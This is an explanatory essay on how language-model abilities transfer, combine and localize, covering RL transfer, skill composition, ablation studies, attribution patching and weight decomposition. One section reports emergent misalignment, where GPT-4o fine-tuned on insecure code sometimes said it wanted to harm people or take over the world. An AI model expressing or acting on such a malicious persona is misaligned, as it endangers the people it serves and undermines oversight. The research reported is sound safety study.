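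The direction of transfer also varies between studies. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on any other domain improved mathematics, but in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on others. Training on mathematics helped with code, database queries and general questions, while training on database queries lowered mathematics scores by four points. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation, judged by a model of human preferences, also greatly improved reasoning and coding. Training on problems with checkable answers helped conversation much less. It therefore seems unlikely that some abilities always support others in a fixed order. The result depends on the model, its earlier training and the reward.

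#### When the order of training matters

The same pair of domains can show both transfer and interference. Training on mathematics raised the untrained model's science score, but when Yang and colleagues trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4% after the mathematics training. When they reversed the order, the model reached 40.8% in science and kept its mathematics score.

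Earlier training can also make a new domain harder to learn. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic reached only 64% in logic, although logic came last. It reached 88% when trained on logic alone. When Yang and colleagues mixed all three domains from the start, the model reached 95% in logic and 40% in science, but scored about two points lower in mathematics. Much of the interference therefore came from training on the domains in sequence, as in the example with two parameters, rather than from a conflict between the abilities.

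### Whether two skills add up to their combination

On the toolbox picture, a model with two skills should be able to use one after the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that change strings of letters. One function removes adjacent duplicate letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn to "letter" gives "leter" and then "retel". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not guess from their names what they did.

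Yuan and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy further on single functions and another on pairs. The tests used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

The copy trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no triples. An accumulation of small errors can't explain such a large gap. In more than half of its answers to triples, the model ignored the nesting of the functions.

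The copy that practised pairs solved about 30% of triples and 15% of chains of four, which it had never practised. Most of its remaining mistakes were slips within a single function. Supervised training on correct solutions to the same pairs worked much worse, reaching 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on triples.

The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number problems. After practice on pairs of string functions it solved 35%, compared with 20% after practice on single functions. A model that had practised pairs but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Combining skills therefore seems to be a separate ability that transfers between tasks, but only helps if the model already has the basic skills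 the new task requires.

This complicates the weakest-link argument, because the weak link may be the ability to combine skills rather than any single skill. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar gap between separate and combined skills in operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Training on single operations barely improved performance on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, but training on sequences maintained or improved performance on single operations. The pattern held for three models from different families.

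#### A reply, and a possible reconciliation

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result in *Select and Improve* that seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result. They used supervised training to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11 with unfamiliar symbols, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. The model improved substantially during reinforcement learning if the supervised training had included some two-part problems, but did not improve at all if it had included only separate problems, even though the model had the individual skills. They concluded that reinforcement learning can extend an ability to combine skills but cannot create one.

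The results may differ because one model succeeded by luck more often than the other. These reinforcement learning algorithms typically compare several attempts at the same problem, so they have nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to longer chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised practice on combined examples first raised accuracy to 40–48%, depending on the functions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%.

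Whether a model can combine skills it learned separately also depends on the kind of combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed at problems that needed both. But in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that practised writing simulations with single features, such as gravity or a moving box, solved 60–70% of problems with new combinations of features, up from nearly zero. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code fairly directly, while combining two mathematical techniques may require a new idea. If this is right, skills behave most like separable parts when the task itself is modular.

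Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found a case in which a model lacked only the ability to choose between methods, at least on easy problems. Some of their models learned to work forwards from the start of a problem, some learned to work backwards from the result, and some learned both but picked between them at random. All three types scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the models with both methods rose from 47% to 96%, while the forward-only models went from 57% to 58%. So models with similar scores can respond very differently to the same training. But when the models with both methods practised only short problems, they learned to choose better but reached just 60% on the long ones, because their backward method still needed improvement.

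### A narrow change that spreads

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the model then sometimes said that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code requested for educational purposes, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

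These experiments concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. GPT-4o could presumably have written a threat before this training. The results are still relevant because they show that two behaviours with no obvious connection can share a cause inside the network.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that cause. They reproduced the effect with bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning. To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave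 better. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

On this explanation, training on insecure code strengthens a general tendency to act like a malicious character, because a malicious character would write such code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). When they searched a million web documents for text related to those features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

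This spread of misalignment doesn't happen in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Betley and colleagues had seen one of their strongest effects in a model with 32 billion. When misalignment did appear, it was usually late in training. In seven affected training runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, so developers could often have avoided it by stopping early.

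Stopping training early did not prevent misalignment when the models trained on reckless medical advice. All twelve became misaligned on the main test, on average less than 40% of the way through learning the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this happened because the advice is much closer in meaning to the test, which asks about harm and safety. A developer may therefore be able to separate a narrow skill from a distantly related disposition, but not from one that the skill directly expresses.

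### The usual pattern for each method

Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers tends to improve the trained domain and a few related ones but interfere with others, especially when the answers are unlike what the model would have written itself. Reinforcement learning more often improves other domains too, mainly subjects covered in pretraining, and has little effect on unfamiliar kinds of problem. It can still cause interference when developers train on one domain after another, but mixing the domains reduces this. Training a model on separate skills often fails to teach it to combine them. Reinforcement learning on tasks that combine the skills can teach this if the model already succeeds at some of those tasks. Most of the controlled experiments on abilities used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in much larger commercial models.

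## Removing parts of a network to see which abilities fail

Training experiments show which abilities change together, but not whether those abilities use the same parts of the network. To find out, researchers remove parts of a trained network and test what it can no longer do. Psychologists have long studied patients with brain injuries in a similar way, and have worked out how such evidence can mislead.

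### Double dissociation

Losing one ability while keeping another, called a single dissociation, is weak evidence that the two depend on separate parts. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but run badly because running demands more of the same knee.

In a double dissociation, damage in one place impairs task 1 much more than task 2, and damage in another place does the opposite. This is better evidence because one task being harder can't explain both results. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a classic pair of patients with reading problems. One could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of words with irregular spellings. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. A natural explanation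 is that the brain has one route for spelling rules and another for whole words.

Two patients can each do better on a different task even when both tasks rely on a single shared resource, if the patients have different amounts of damage. Suppose performance on task 1 falls steadily as damage increases, while performance on task 2 stays high and then drops sharply. A mildly injured patient might score 70% on task 1 and 95% on task 2, and a severely injured patient 30% and 10%. Each does better on a different task, but the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both. If the tasks depend on different parts of the brain, each patient should outscore the other on one of them.

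### Estimating what each neuron contributes

Researchers can choose exactly which parts of a neural network to damage, but a large language model has more than a million neurons, and testing them one by one would take too long. Attribution patching estimates the importance of all of them at once.

The method uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, so that a different answer becomes correct. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". An exact test would run the model on the first prompt, replace one neuron's activation with its value from the second, and measure how much the model's preference for "are" weakens. Attribution patching approximates the result with a formula:

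attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron with an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and a gradient of 0.4, gets a score of (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron with the same difference in activation but a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.02, because its activation hardly affects the choice of verb.

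According to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), the method needs only two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. It is this fast because it assumes that effects are linear, so that doubling the change in a neuron's activation doubles the effect on the answer. The estimate can be badly wrong where the effect levels off, so researchers usually check the most important neurons by intervening on them directly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction that accounts for curvature.

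### Four kinds of ability in six models

In the human brain, largely separate networks support language, formal reasoning, and reasoning about physical objects and other people. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models are divided in the same way. It uses 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. A physical task might be to predict whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and a social one to infer how someone feels after losing a competition.

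They ran the tasks on six open models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between the lists for each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for pairs in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

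At these rates, two lists of 2,000 neurons share about 460 neurons if the tasks are in the same domain and about 120 if they are in different domains. So even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. The domains are also far from completely separate, since two random lists of that length from a model with two million neurons would share only about two. Still, the overlap follows the domains closely. When Han and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups' agreement with the four domains was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

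To test whether the neurons matter, they took the list for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced each listed neuron's activation with its value from the alternative version of the problem. Across 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The table gives the average losses by domain.

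| Domain | Its own neurons, its own tasks | Its own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Physical reasoning is less distinct, and the result for social reasoning is weak. Interfering with other domains' neurons reduced performance on social tasks about half as much as interfering with the social neurons, and neither comparison for social reasoning was statistically significant. The overall average loss of 25.9 points obscures these differences because formal reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would give an average loss of 19.1 points.

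In an example from open-ended writing, Han and colleagues asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, the physics stayed correct but the grammar broke down. When they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons, the sentences stayed grammatical but the conclusions were wrong.

#### Whether the prompts explain the pattern

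Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the neurons might be responding to the topic rather than doing the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity. With the best of four similarity measures, the groups agreed with the domains at 0.39, half the figure for neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their prompt similarity would predict. However, the effect of being in the same domain was much smaller after adjusting for the meaning of whole sentences (0.14) than after adjusting for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so some of the overlap probably comes from shared content. Shared format may also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples.

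As another check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions of a problem correctly for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on the reasoning pairs because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions.

The supplement shows a weaker version of the modular pattern in GPT-2, although the main text describes it as absent. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. The difference is good evidence that the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern, since GPT-2 received the same ones. It is weaker evidence that the pattern depends on being able to solve the tasks, because GPT-2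 is also nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models.

#### Whether the abilities really fail

The separation is clearest among the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues extended the lists from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with the neurons on these longer lists lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. Han and colleagues point out that long lists are bound to overlap more, and that the less important neurons may be less specialised. Both points are reasonable, but the second would mean that much of the network's contribution to a task comes from neurons that also serve other domains.

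The size of the losses also depends on the replacement value. An activation from the alternative problem is misleading as well as uninformative, because that problem has a different answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the same neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss in formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the loss in physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 3.7. Replacing activations with their averages gave similarly small losses. The losses across domains also shrank, to 1.3 points or less, so the separation did not depend on the method. But the model could still solve most of the problems without these neurons, so the larger losses mainly show which neurons carry the answer, not how much the model depends on them.

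The tasks also limit the conclusion. Each has a short answer, and Han and colleagues kept only problems that the model could already solve in both versions. If models have something like the executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory, such as keeping track of a goal, these short problems would probably not reveal it. Han and colleagues also measured attribution only at the last token of the prompt, so their lists would omit neurons that matter only while the model processes earlier words. Those neurons could include many that all four domains share.

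### Removing attention heads

Benchmarks that require longer answers are a harder test. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such benchmarks for mathematics and coding in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They removed attention heads instead of neurons, looking for the few heads whose removal most damages a chosen ability.

The obvious method is to remove each head in turn and repeat the benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this takes 1,024 evaluations to find the first head and about as many again for each further one. Bair and colleagues instead removed many heads at once, in different random combinations, and fitted a formula to the resulting scores:

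score = baseline + the sum of xⱼ over all removed heads + error

Here xⱼ is the effect of removing head j. With 100 evaluations and 1,024 unknown effects, many sets of effects would fit the scores. Bair and colleagues therefore added a penalty proportional to the total size of the effects, which sets most of them to exactly zero. If only k of N heads matter and their effects roughly add up, the number of evaluations needed grows with k log(N/k) rather than with N. With 100 evaluations, this method found five heads whose removal lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 48 points. The one-at-a-time search used 5,120 evaluations to find five whose removal lowered it by 55 points.

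The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, after removing five heads from each model. The general score is an average over four benchmarks of common sense, reading and knowledge. The coding score is from MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

| Model | Mathematics heads: GSM8K | Mathematics heads: general | Coding heads: MBPP | Coding heads: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
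| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |

Removing five of Qwen-2.5-7B's 784 attention heads destroyed much of its ability at school mathematics but left its general score almost unchanged. Bair and colleagues found similar heads for swearing and rhyming. They argue that larger models localize abilities more strongly, but their results only partly support this, because among the Qwen models the smallest lost the most in coding and the largest lost the least in mathematics.

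In Llama-3.1-8B, removing heads chosen using one mathematics test also lowered scores on another test with a different answer format. The format matters because GSM8K requires a written solution, while the general benchmarks only require choosing an answer, so the heads chosen using GSM8K might have mattered for writing long answers rather than for mathematics. Removing those heads also lowered scores by 60 points on a separate arithmetic test, which Bair and colleagues ran as multiple choice. Removing heads chosen using the arithmetic test lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points.

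These heads may do something narrower than "mathematics". Two of them account for 35 points of Llama's drop on GSM8K. Earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A model that can't pick out the numbers will fail at almost any calculation, even if the rest of its mathematical ability is intact. As in the weakest-link argument, many problems depend on the same small operation, so removing a few parts can disable an ability that is not stored in them.

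Bair and colleagues describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they kept the heads for one task and removed most of the others, and the model performed poorly. The mathematics heads therefore can't work as a mathematics module on their own. The set of five heads is also not very stable. With 100 evaluations, only about a third of the five heads matched those from a search that tested each head separately, although the two most important ones were found more often.

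#### Heads that everything needs

Bair and colleagues also found "universal heads", which several abilities depend on, in five of the six models. Removing one such head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its average mathematics score by 81 points, its coding score by 63 and its general score by 38. The model then produced degenerate text. For example, it answered every MBPP problem with a function that checks whether a number is prime.

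The task-specific effects in the table exclude the universal heads, which Bair and colleagues filtered out before measuring. Their method had sometimes selected these heads as important for a task, correctly, since the task fails without them. The small general losses therefore show what happens when only the remaining heads are removed, not all the heads that mathematics needs. A model's mathematical ability depends on some fairly specialised heads and on others that it shares with nearly every other ability.

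Some heads may be specific to a question format rather than a subject. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced scores to chance on several multiple-choice knowledge tests covering different subjects. Scores on common-sense and reading benchmarks hardly changed. A researcher who had tested only biology might have concluded that the head was specific to biology.

### When removing a part helps

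Removing heads can also make a model better at a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters. They tested each head separately, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of those ten. They then measured the best combination on questions they had not used in the search.

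Accuracy improved in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, where removing up to three heads raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% without further training. The other gains ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 points. Because the test questions were new, the largest gain is unlikely to be an artifact of how the heads were selected, though some of the small gains may be due to chance.

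Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation based on conflict between tasks. In their simplified model, an input U, randomly 1 or −1, appears in two equally common tasks. The network should ignore U on task A and multiply it by a on task B. If the network multiplies U by t on both tasks, its average squared error from this input is t² on task A and (a − t)² on task B. The total is smallest when t = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each task.

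They prove that training can concentrate the response to U in one attention head. Removing that head sets t to 0, so the error on task A disappears and the error on task B rises to a². If a is 2, for example, the error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4, so the head reduced the total error even though it made task A worse.

Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this happened in SmolLM3. Their main results give accuracy only on the task that each set of heads was chosen to improve, so they don't show whether another ability got worse. Either way, the improvement is a problem for the missing-skill argument, because SmolLM3 already had what it needed to answer many of the arithmetic questions it got wrong, and other parts of the network were interfering.

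### Abilities that share units

Whether abilities look separate depends partly on how finely researchers divide them. Han and colleagues treated language as one domain, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared ten tasks in five models and found little overlap even between the circuits for different tasks of grammar and word form. The circuit for one such task could partly perform another, which is some sign of a common mechanism, but the experiment did not find a single language network.

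In contrast, *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that theory of mind and pragmatic language understanding share units. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, while pragmatic language understanding includes skills such as recognising that a remark is ironic. Across 48 models, average scores on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68. A correlation between benchmark scores does not show that the tasks use the same parts of a network, so the researchers also removed units from 20 of the models.

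The researchers located the units by comparing closely matched stories, a method from brain imaging. In one kind of story, someone has a false belief about where their keys are. In the other, a printed bus timetable is out of date. Both involve false information, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. The researchers selected units that responded differently to the two kinds, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of units that responded similarly to both.

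Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing the control units did. Scores on two tests of general language ability did not clearly fall. These results supported five of the researchers' six predictions about the effects of removal. The sixth was that removal would lower pragmatics scores more than general language scores, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. That prediction matters most for separability, because unless it is confirmed, the results don't show that the units are specific to social understanding.

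The evidence for sharing has other weaknesses. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the effect on theory of mind was 0.25 compared with the intact network, but only 0.06 compared with the control. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing any units at all. Removing the theory-of-mind units also impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow objects as a story moves or changes them. Following a false belief about keys requires tracking where the keys are, so the shared units may do this more basic job. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. It fits the weak separation of social reasoning that Han and colleagues found.

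### Dissociation without modules

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that researchers can be wrong to infer from a double dissociation, as they usually do, that two tasks depend on separate modules. The case involved two real patients. One could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. This pattern would naturally suggest that the brain stores the two kinds of word separately.

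Plaut studied a small network that mapped 40 written words to their meanings and then to their pronunciations. It represented each meaning as a set of features, with fewer features for abstract words. A group of "clean-up" units corrected meanings that were only roughly right. Damaging the connections that carried information from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while damaging the clean-up connections mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

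The two sets of connections handle different stages of reading, and every word uses both, so neither is a module for one kind of word. Concrete words have richer meanings, so clean-up helps them more, and the network can read them better when the signal from the letters is poor. Abstract words depend more on that signal.

Ten years later, Bullinaria argued that the disagreement was largely about the word "module", since the two places that Plaut damaged do have different functions. Bullinaria's own simulations also suggested that results from small networks can be misleading, because a single unit can have so much influence that random damage produces almost any pattern of loss. In larger networks these accidents average out, and the items that were easiest to learn are usually the last to fail. A genuine double dissociation then appeared only between irregular items that were very common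 in training and regular items that were rare.

Malharin and colleagues later tried a network even simpler than Plaut's, with no hidden layer. Random damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but in some copies of the network it impaired concrete words more. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more. They conclude that damage to one set of connections can produce a double dissociation. However, the exceptions came from random damage to small networks, where Bullinaria would expect such results to occur by chance.

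Accidents of this kind can't explain the results of Han and colleagues, because they found the same pattern in six models with over a million neurons each, averaged over many pairs of tasks. Plaut's explanation is harder to rule out. For example, the "physical reasoning" neurons might represent materials and shapes, which matter more in physical problems than in others. Removing them would then harm physical reasoning most, even if the reasoning itself happened elsewhere. The comparison with sentence meanings makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely, but it can't rule out that the tasks differ in what they require the network to represent.

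Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, but that patterns of damage can still rule out theories that fail to reproduce them. Results from language models rule out some theories, including the theory that every ability uses all of a network's parts equally. If that were true, removing five attention heads could not eliminate most of a model's ability to do school mathematics while changing its general score by no more than about a point.

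### Parts that compensate for each other

Removing a part can also have too little effect to show how much the network normally relies on it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer while a language model was recalling a fact, a later attention layer increased its contribution and made up for some of the loss. This is surprising because models don't lose layers in ordinary use, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce this compensation.

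Single heads can have backups too. In one well-studied task, a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and certain heads copy the right name to the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that when researchers removed those heads, backup heads took over some of the copying, and heads that normally make the right name less likely had less effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that such compensation is widespread but imperfect, and that its strength varies from head to head.

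If a network can still perform a task after some neurons are removed, the task may not need those neurons, or other parts of the network may compensate for their loss. This makes the small losses across domains harder to interpret. When Han and colleagues interfered with the language neurons, arithmetic performance barely fell, but the intact model might have used those neurons for arithmetic. Compensation could also help explain why setting neurons to zero did so little harm within domains.

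Bair and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem because it removes many heads at once. Some of the random combinations will include both a head and its backup, and the score will then fall. But the formula adds up the effects of individual heads, so it can only approximate a case in which removing either head alone does no harm but removing both does serious harm. It would also divide the credit for a component spread across several heads.

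### Finding a part and changing it

For the missing-skill argument, a developer would locate an ability in order to improve it without affecting the rest. But the part of a network that matters most for an ability is not necessarily the best part to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model.

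They located each fact with a method called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", an intact model might give "Seattle" a probability of 92%. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to almost zero. They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If this brings back most of the lost probability, those layers must carry information about the fact.

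Next, Hase and colleagues edited the model to give a false answer instead, changing one layer at a time with a method called ROME. If a layer stores a fact, edits should work best there. In tests on 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At the layer that ROME normally edits, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects.

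These percentages exaggerate the failure a little. ROME's edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, which left much more for the tracing results to explain. They never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The finding also held for a second dataset, a different model and a different way of locating the facts.

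Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where information passes through the network on its way to the answer, but not necessarily where an edit will work, because changing one layer can override what other layers contribute. They caution that their conclusion may not apply to larger models or to other kinds of knowledge. A fact such as the location of the Space Needle is also much simpler than an ability. Still, Nguyen and colleagues found the heads whose removal improved arithmetic by searching directly for improvement, not by mapping where arithmetic happens.

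## Splitting a network's weights into components

Engineers divide a network into neurons and attention heads before training, but nothing about training requires the operations it produces to match those divisions. Training can spread one operation over several heads or pack several operations into one neuron. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to divide a network into parts that emerge during training.

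### Features that split

The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona". It converts the activations of one layer, perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a much longer list in which almost every number is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training rewards rebuilding them accurately and using few nonzero numbers. Ideally, each position in the list represents one feature.

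The features depend on how long a list the researchers allow. A short list might include a general feature for punctuation marks. A longer list may instead have one feature for commas and another for question marks, with no general punctuation feature (*Tree SAE*, 2026). Researchers call this feature splitting. Training encourages it because describing a comma as "punctuation" plus "comma" takes two nonzero numbers, while "punctuation mark that is a comma" takes only one. The same pressure can leave gaps in a general feature, such as a feature for words starting with S that is inactive on "short" (*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, 2026).

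Some splits have no meaning that a person can recognise. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) applied autoencoders to a model completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The autoencoders split a single two-way distinction, the order of the names, into ten or more features, each active on its own small group of sentences. Similar features appeared with different training data, so overfitting is unlikely to be the only cause.

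A longer list of features isn't necessarily closer to the smallest units either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. *C²R* (2026) reports a training method that reduces feature splitting. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a finer split may reflect real structure in the model or may only improve the autoencoder's own score. The number of features, like the number of factors in benchmark scores, therefore depends on the researchers' settings as well as on the model.

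### From activity to weights

A sparse autoencoder divides up a network's activity, which changes with every input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing up the weights instead. Weights multiply a layer's inputs and make up nearly all of a network's parameters. Their method treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists of the same length that add up to it. For example, the weights (3, 5) might be split into (3, 1) and (0, 4).

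Ideally, each of these components does one job. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single component could contain the whole fact, even if it involves neurons scattered over several layers. Setting that component to zero should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

There are endless ways to write one list of weights as a sum of others, so Braun and colleagues imposed three requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need few of them for any one input, and each should be simple. The method worked on toy networks for which they already knew the right answer. It needed too much memory for anything larger, because every component took up as much memory as the whole network. They wrote of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist",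 which left that question open.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by using much smaller pieces. Most of a network's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one. It responds to a single input pattern, v, and produces a single output pattern, u. For an input x,

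output = (v · x) u

where v · x means multiplying the matching numbers in v and x and adding up the results. Suppose v is (1, −1) and u is (2, 6). For the input (5, 3), v · x is 5 − 3 = 2, so the piece outputs (4, 12). For the input (3, 3), v · x is 0 and the piece outputs nothing, so removing it would make no difference on that input. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces like this. The method allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that it can separate mechanisms that are in superposition.

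Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried the method on the smallest version of GPT-2, using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found one piece active only on "Woods" and two active only on parts of Bryant's name. Suppressing those pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on other facts. But with the "Woods" piece suppressed, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The piece therefore covered only part of the fact, the link from the athlete to the sport.

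### Testing every combination

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the method reached a complete language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The new version is called adversarial parameter decomposition, and it has four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few pieces as possible for any one input.
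- Researchers can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Under the third requirement, pieces count as needed even if their effects cancel out. Suppose piece A raises the score of a certain word by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5. A weaker test would count both as unneeded because removing them together changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score.

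The stricter rule also excludes decompositions that are just lookup tables. A decomposition could contain one piece for every training example, built to give the right output for that example. Each input would then need only one piece, but the pieces would reveal nothing about how the network works. Such a decomposition fails under the stricter rule because leaving some of the other pieces in place would interfere with the output.

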